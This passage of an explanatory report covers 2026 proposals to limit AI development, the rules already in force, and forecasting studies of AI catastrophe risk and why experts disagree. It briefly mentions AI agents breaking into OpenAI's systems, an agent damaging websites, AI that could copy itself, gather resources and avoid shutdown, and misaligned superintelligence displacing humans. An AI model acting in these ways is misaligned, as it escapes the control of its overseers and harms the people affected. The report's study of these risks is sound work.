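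On a podcast from Andreessen's firm on 6 December 2026, Altman asked for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement can go. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that his confidence in full recursive self-improvement going well for people is "not super-high". These limits seem more important to him than a rule that everyone gets to use a model before its developer uses it for automated research.

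Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI can become, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had reached this conclusion with regret.

Altman's main reason for the limit is that people need to understand AI well enough to predict what it will do. In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the podcast, he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, but that he can't confidently predict 2029. He wants the limit to be temporary because he expects people to become smarter too. He still expects huge benefits, including an end to the common cold, but he now wants to limit how much people have to adapt to, whereas in 2025 he trusted them to adapt to whatever came.

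The proposal is still vague. Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to set the limit, while Stanciuc reports that he wants AI companies to agree on one. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, so they would probably need the government's help. There is also no single scale for measuring how much smarter an AI is than people. A model can solve a famous mathematical problem and still make mistakes in office work that a careful employee would avoid.

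Brockman's position has also changed a lot. In 2025 he and Andreessen's firm were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws. Other executives had already shifted by September 2026, when major developers backed Amodei's first call to slow down, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Axios lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the supporters.

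### Those who reject new limits

Andreessen's firm still opposes a pause. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and compared deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. This is the most extreme form of the argument that delaying AI does harm, and it holds only if faster AI doesn't cause more deaths than it prevents.

Amodei's November plan also met hostility from the right. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of the rules that govern it. The Patriot Post asks in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) who would benefit most from the rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

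Andreessen's complaint that only large companies can afford to comply with regulation is a weak objection to a limit such as SB 27, which exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. A more serious worry is that a common speed limit could preserve the companies' current ranking, since a company in fifth place could no longer overtake the leaders by automating its research first. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period. This fits Sacks's suspicion, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the same rule would stop Anthropic from pulling far ahead.

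Limits are harder to enforce abroad. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and one reason Amodei gives for not pausing is the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first. He wants to keep export controls on chips while working with China on safety, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments could use a hotline to warn each other about accidents, but not to check whether the other side is obeying a limit.

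### Those who find the limits too weak

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that none of this would prevent a disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow AI systems by training them and don't understand the result, so nobody can be sure that a superintelligence shares human aims before it is too late to correct it. A 90-day wait doesn't help if researchers don't know how to fix what they find. They want an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere. The treaty would require monitoring of even small groups of powerful chips, and they suggest a threshold of eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would have to be willing to destroy data centres that broke the rules.

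Their plan needs far more intrusive inspections than Buterin's, and a war over a data centre could kill millions. But if they are right that the first superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, slowing its arrival by a few months would only postpone the disaster.

*On the adolescence of technology*, a critique of Amodei's January 2026 essay, mocks his strategy for relying on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute. The November plan partly addresses this objection by calling for action before an emergency. Lifland and colleagues also want a more lasting slowdown, but they consider SB 27 a useful step because it would give people time to arrange one and to do more safety research. Some of them advised an organisation that sponsors the bill.

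### The rules already in force

The table compares the main proposals with rules that already exist.

| Limit | Who has to act | What triggers it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's computing cut (proposed) | Three international bodies | Signs of an AI catastrophe | Inspectors, through random checks |
| Amodei's wait (proposed) | The developer | A much stronger model | Auditors, and evaluators inside the company |
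| Altman's limit (proposed) | Governments or AI companies | AI too far beyond human understanding | He has not said |
| EU AI Act | The developer | Usually, training that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Training that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations | State officials |
| US federal framework | The developer, voluntarily | The planned release of a top model | Federal officials |

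The European Union already requires part of what Amodei wants. Since August 2025 its AI Act has made developers of the most powerful general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But it doesn't make a developer wait before using a new model for research. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

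Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It is a transparency law, so a company can keep training if it makes the required disclosures and follows its published plan.

The US federal government has no general licensing law for AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

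In practice the government has gone further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats this as de facto licensing.

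This shows that a government can stop the release of a leading model within days, which counts against the claim that limits on AI can't be enforced. But companies don't know in advance what will trigger such an order, and outsiders can't easily judge whether officials use the power for safety or for politics. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Amodei's law would at least make the triggers public. Any federal version would now have to pass through a divided government, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in a second article.

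## How large forecasters and researchers think the risk is

Whether a limit on AI does more good than harm depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Published estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. Some of the people who disagree most have spent months trying to persuade one another.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI and other dangers and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and then revised them. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for those questions FRI rewarded people for predicting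 the other participants' forecasts.

The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war. Experts put the chance of extinction from all causes at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%.

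Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since no result would embarrass them for decades. People who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This may explain why the debate stalled, but it doesn't show which side is wrong, because sceptics can look for confirmation too.

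There were also practical reasons. Participants mostly argued through written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Checking the forecasts against AI progress

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. On the questions about three language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters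 had thought only 2.3% likely.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that FRI could check, which included climate and weapons. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

A good short-range record shows that someone weighs ordinary evidence well, but it can't directly test a forecast of extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 0.38%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022. The first then gives humanity a 99.7% chance of surviving to 2030, and the second gives 99.96%. Survival to 2030 would therefore favour the second forecast by a factor of only 1.003, which is almost no evidence. Kurzweil's predictions about gadgets are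 similarly limited as a guide to whether superintelligence would be safe.

Readers can still use a forecaster's record to test the reasons behind a forecast. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022 should therefore raise their estimates. Even 1% is well below the experts' 3%, so different expectations about how fast AI will advance explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

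### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

To look for the rest of the explanation, FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability of one by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

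The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is difficult, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

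Participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Sceptics thought this only 1% likely, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. For one typical pair of participants, the gap of about 23 percentage points would grow to 30 if AI had these abilities and shrink to 19 if it didn't. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each answer was, the expected gap was only about one point smaller.

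Other discoveries would matter to only one group. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if experts they trusted agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. In 2026, agents broke into OpenAI's systems, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, though evading a determined attempt at shutdown is harder than getting past a company's security.

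The groups were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and more outcomes. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. So the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The 2026 expert panel

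The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from 19 May to 10 June. The panel used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, and experts estimated the risk for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks.

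If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. These are conditional forecasts, so neither set is the experts' overall estimate. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk fivefold, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed in their written explanations that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which supports a link between speed and risk.

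The figures for rapid progress imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. If that is right, the danger continues after advanced AI has arrived safely, contrary to an assumption in some of the optimists' timing models.

Experts think smaller disasters are far more likely. They give a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters give 70% and the public 35%. Some panellists think such events would push governments to act before anything worse happened. This is a version of the optimists' argument that people will have chances to intervene.

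### AI researchers and company insiders

Tournaments and panels are small, but 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered at least some questions in a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The average was about 16%, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

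Company insiders have more information about the newest models, but their figures are often less precise. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He didn't define this as extinction or give a date. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its alignment methods, argued in a November 2025 essay that today's models are fairly well aligned but that the hardest problems are still to come. One example is supervising systems more intelligent than their supervisors. This may be one reason someone can see encouraging results at work and still think the risk is high.

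### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The table gives the medians from the main studies.

| Who answered | When | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
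| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, at the end | 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, at the end | 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% |
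| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 10% |

The estimates in the table cover very different outcomes, so they shouldn't be read as one estimate changing over time. A disaster that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe in the tournament but not as extinction. A comfortable life under machines that nobody could remove might count as disempowerment in the AI researchers' survey, but it wouldn't count in any other row. A lasting tyranny could be an existential catastrophe without killing many people. FRI's panel gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

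The period an estimate covers matters too, because even a small yearly risk adds up. A figure with no end date, such as Amodei's, can't be compared with a forecast for 2100.

The wording of a question can change the answer. In a separate FRI survey, members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When FRI asked for odds of one in some number, and listed rare events such as death by lightning for comparison, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The effect is probably weaker for experts, who have usually thought about the subject before, and for superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. In the discussion of FRI's results, an FRI employee agreed that the institute had not spent much time on this kind of effect when it designed the tournament.

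AI researchers' estimates can also be inconsistent. AI Impacts asked some of its respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. When it asked others about AI causing such an outcome in any way, the median was 5%. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning the loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

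FRI, which organises the panel, had to correct its first report on it, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that FRI had misread the answers to one question. FRI had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, but presented their answers as the probability of each level of progress.

The mix of participants may also have affected the results. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, paid for the 2023 study and helped choose its concerned group. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, although the invitation didn't advertise questions on extinction.

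Respondents' estimates also depend partly on other people's. The concerned group in 2023 said its median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. Learning from people who know more is reasonable, but forecasts are less independent when they rely on the same few researchers.

Because of these problems, the decimal places in the estimates mean very little. The studies do support the broad conclusions that many informed people think the risk is at least a few per cent this century, and that people who have looked carefully at the same arguments can give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

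### Facts, forecasts and values

A probability estimate doesn't show where the argument behind it went wrong. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the reasoning of guests on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's views on AI into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the two versions and decided on a final one. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed to hold.

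The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled every other point. The table shows what the root disagreements were about and how common each kind of premise was across all the arguments.

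| Kind of premise | What it states | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A word covers certain things | about 5.5% | about 4% |

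About a fifth of the dispute concerns present or past facts, a ninth concerns values, and two-thirds concerns what will happen and what causes what. In one of the pairs, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who long led Meta's AI laboratory, argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, that people's own AI assistants will filter out hostile AI much as spam filters stop junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that a failure would leave no second chance. Both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safeguards to keep up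 and whether people could recover from a failure.

Across the whole set, pessimists relied most on the idea that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument was that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence. Optimists also argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. Progress in 2026 has weakened the first optimistic argument much more than the second.

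Podcast guests aren't a random sample of informed people, and guests who appear often or make several arguments are counted more than once. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking whether the models had understood each speaker, not whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly. The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues used a different method and also found that the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen, which makes the result more believable.

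Values probably matter more when people decide what to do about the risk than when they estimate it. Bostrom and Häggström could agree that superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether people alive today may take that gamble for longer lives. Debates about other effects of AI also involve a different mix of disagreements. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. On AI companions, a third of all disagreements were about values, since people can agree that a chatbot reduces loneliness and still dispute whether it is a real friend.

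### Who has to prove what

Disagreement over who bears the burden of proof seems to cause a good deal of the dispute, but Koçak and colleagues have no category for it, so their percentages can't measure how much. Andreessen wants those who fear AI to offer a testable hypothesis before anyone restricts AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, says developers must show that their systems are safe, as the makers of any other product must.

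Yampolskiy's survey sorts objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities (superintelligence is too far off, or climate change matters more), technical objections (people can always turn the machine off), safety research itself, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. He answers each briefly. For example, he replies to people who say superintelligence is centuries away that safety could take even longer to work out. In a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) group the objections by the mistake they think each one involves, such as concluding that people needn't worry about something because they don't understand it.

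These surveys are useful as catalogues, and many of the replies are sound, but they are weak evidence about who is right because they assume from the start that the sceptics are mistaken. Yampolskiy compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and appeals to a consensus among AI safety researchers, who mostly chose the field because they were worried. Yet when sceptics point out that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that truth isn't decided by vote. He also argues that even a tiny chance of superintelligence matters when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, but the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution against almost anything.

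His standard of proof is also impossible for any developer to meet. He compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, and says the most anyone can hope to show is some probability above zero that a system will behave safely. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out all advanced AI. Andreessen's standard has the opposite fault, because the only way to test conclusively whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one.

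People's views on the burden of proof also affect their estimates by setting the probability they start from. Suppose two people agree that a new experimental result is five times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in a world where it won't. If one started at 0.1% and the other at 20%, they should move to about 0.5% and 56% respectively. The gap between their estimates grows even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

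The burden may matter less for policy than this suggests. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. People who give very different numbers can therefore support the same safety rules, although the higher figure makes a much stronger case for an outright ban.

### Accusations about motives

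Each side also attributes the other's opinions to self-interest. Yampolskiy compares AI executives and researchers to the tobacco companies that denied the dangers of smoking, because their careers and stock options depend on building AI without restrictions. In the later, more cautious survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise at the start to reveal critics' motivations implicitly, but then say they can't judge in good faith whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

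The opposite charge is that talk of doom helps AI companies. On this view, warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. The warnings can also help those Andreessen calls "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, get the rules they want. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the critics who say that talk of existential risk diverts attention from harms already under way. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats much of the talk about AI's powers as hype.

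Neither charge fits everyone it is aimed at. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would close down the AI companies' most important work, so his warnings are unlikely to be advertising for it. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely. The superforecasters, who gave some of the lowest estimates, were generalists with no AI company to defend.

Someone's motives can show how much to trust their word, but not whether their argument is correct. If an executive would announce a 25% risk whatever the evidence showed, the announcement should change nobody's mind. Amodei published no calculation behind his 25%, so listeners have to rely partly on his judgement and honesty, which makes his interests relevant. Motives matter much less when anyone can check the reasoning, as with the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, or when outsiders can repeat the experiments.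 They matter most where companies keep the evidence secret, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw in October.

The charge of distraction concerns the effect of the warnings, so it could be true even if everyone who gives them is sincere. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but didn't make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. Legislators and foundations could still be distracted, because they have limited time and money to divide between the two. Some work addresses both, however, since the incident reports and outside audits that might provide warning of a dangerous superintelligence would also expose an agent that is damaging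 other people's websites today.
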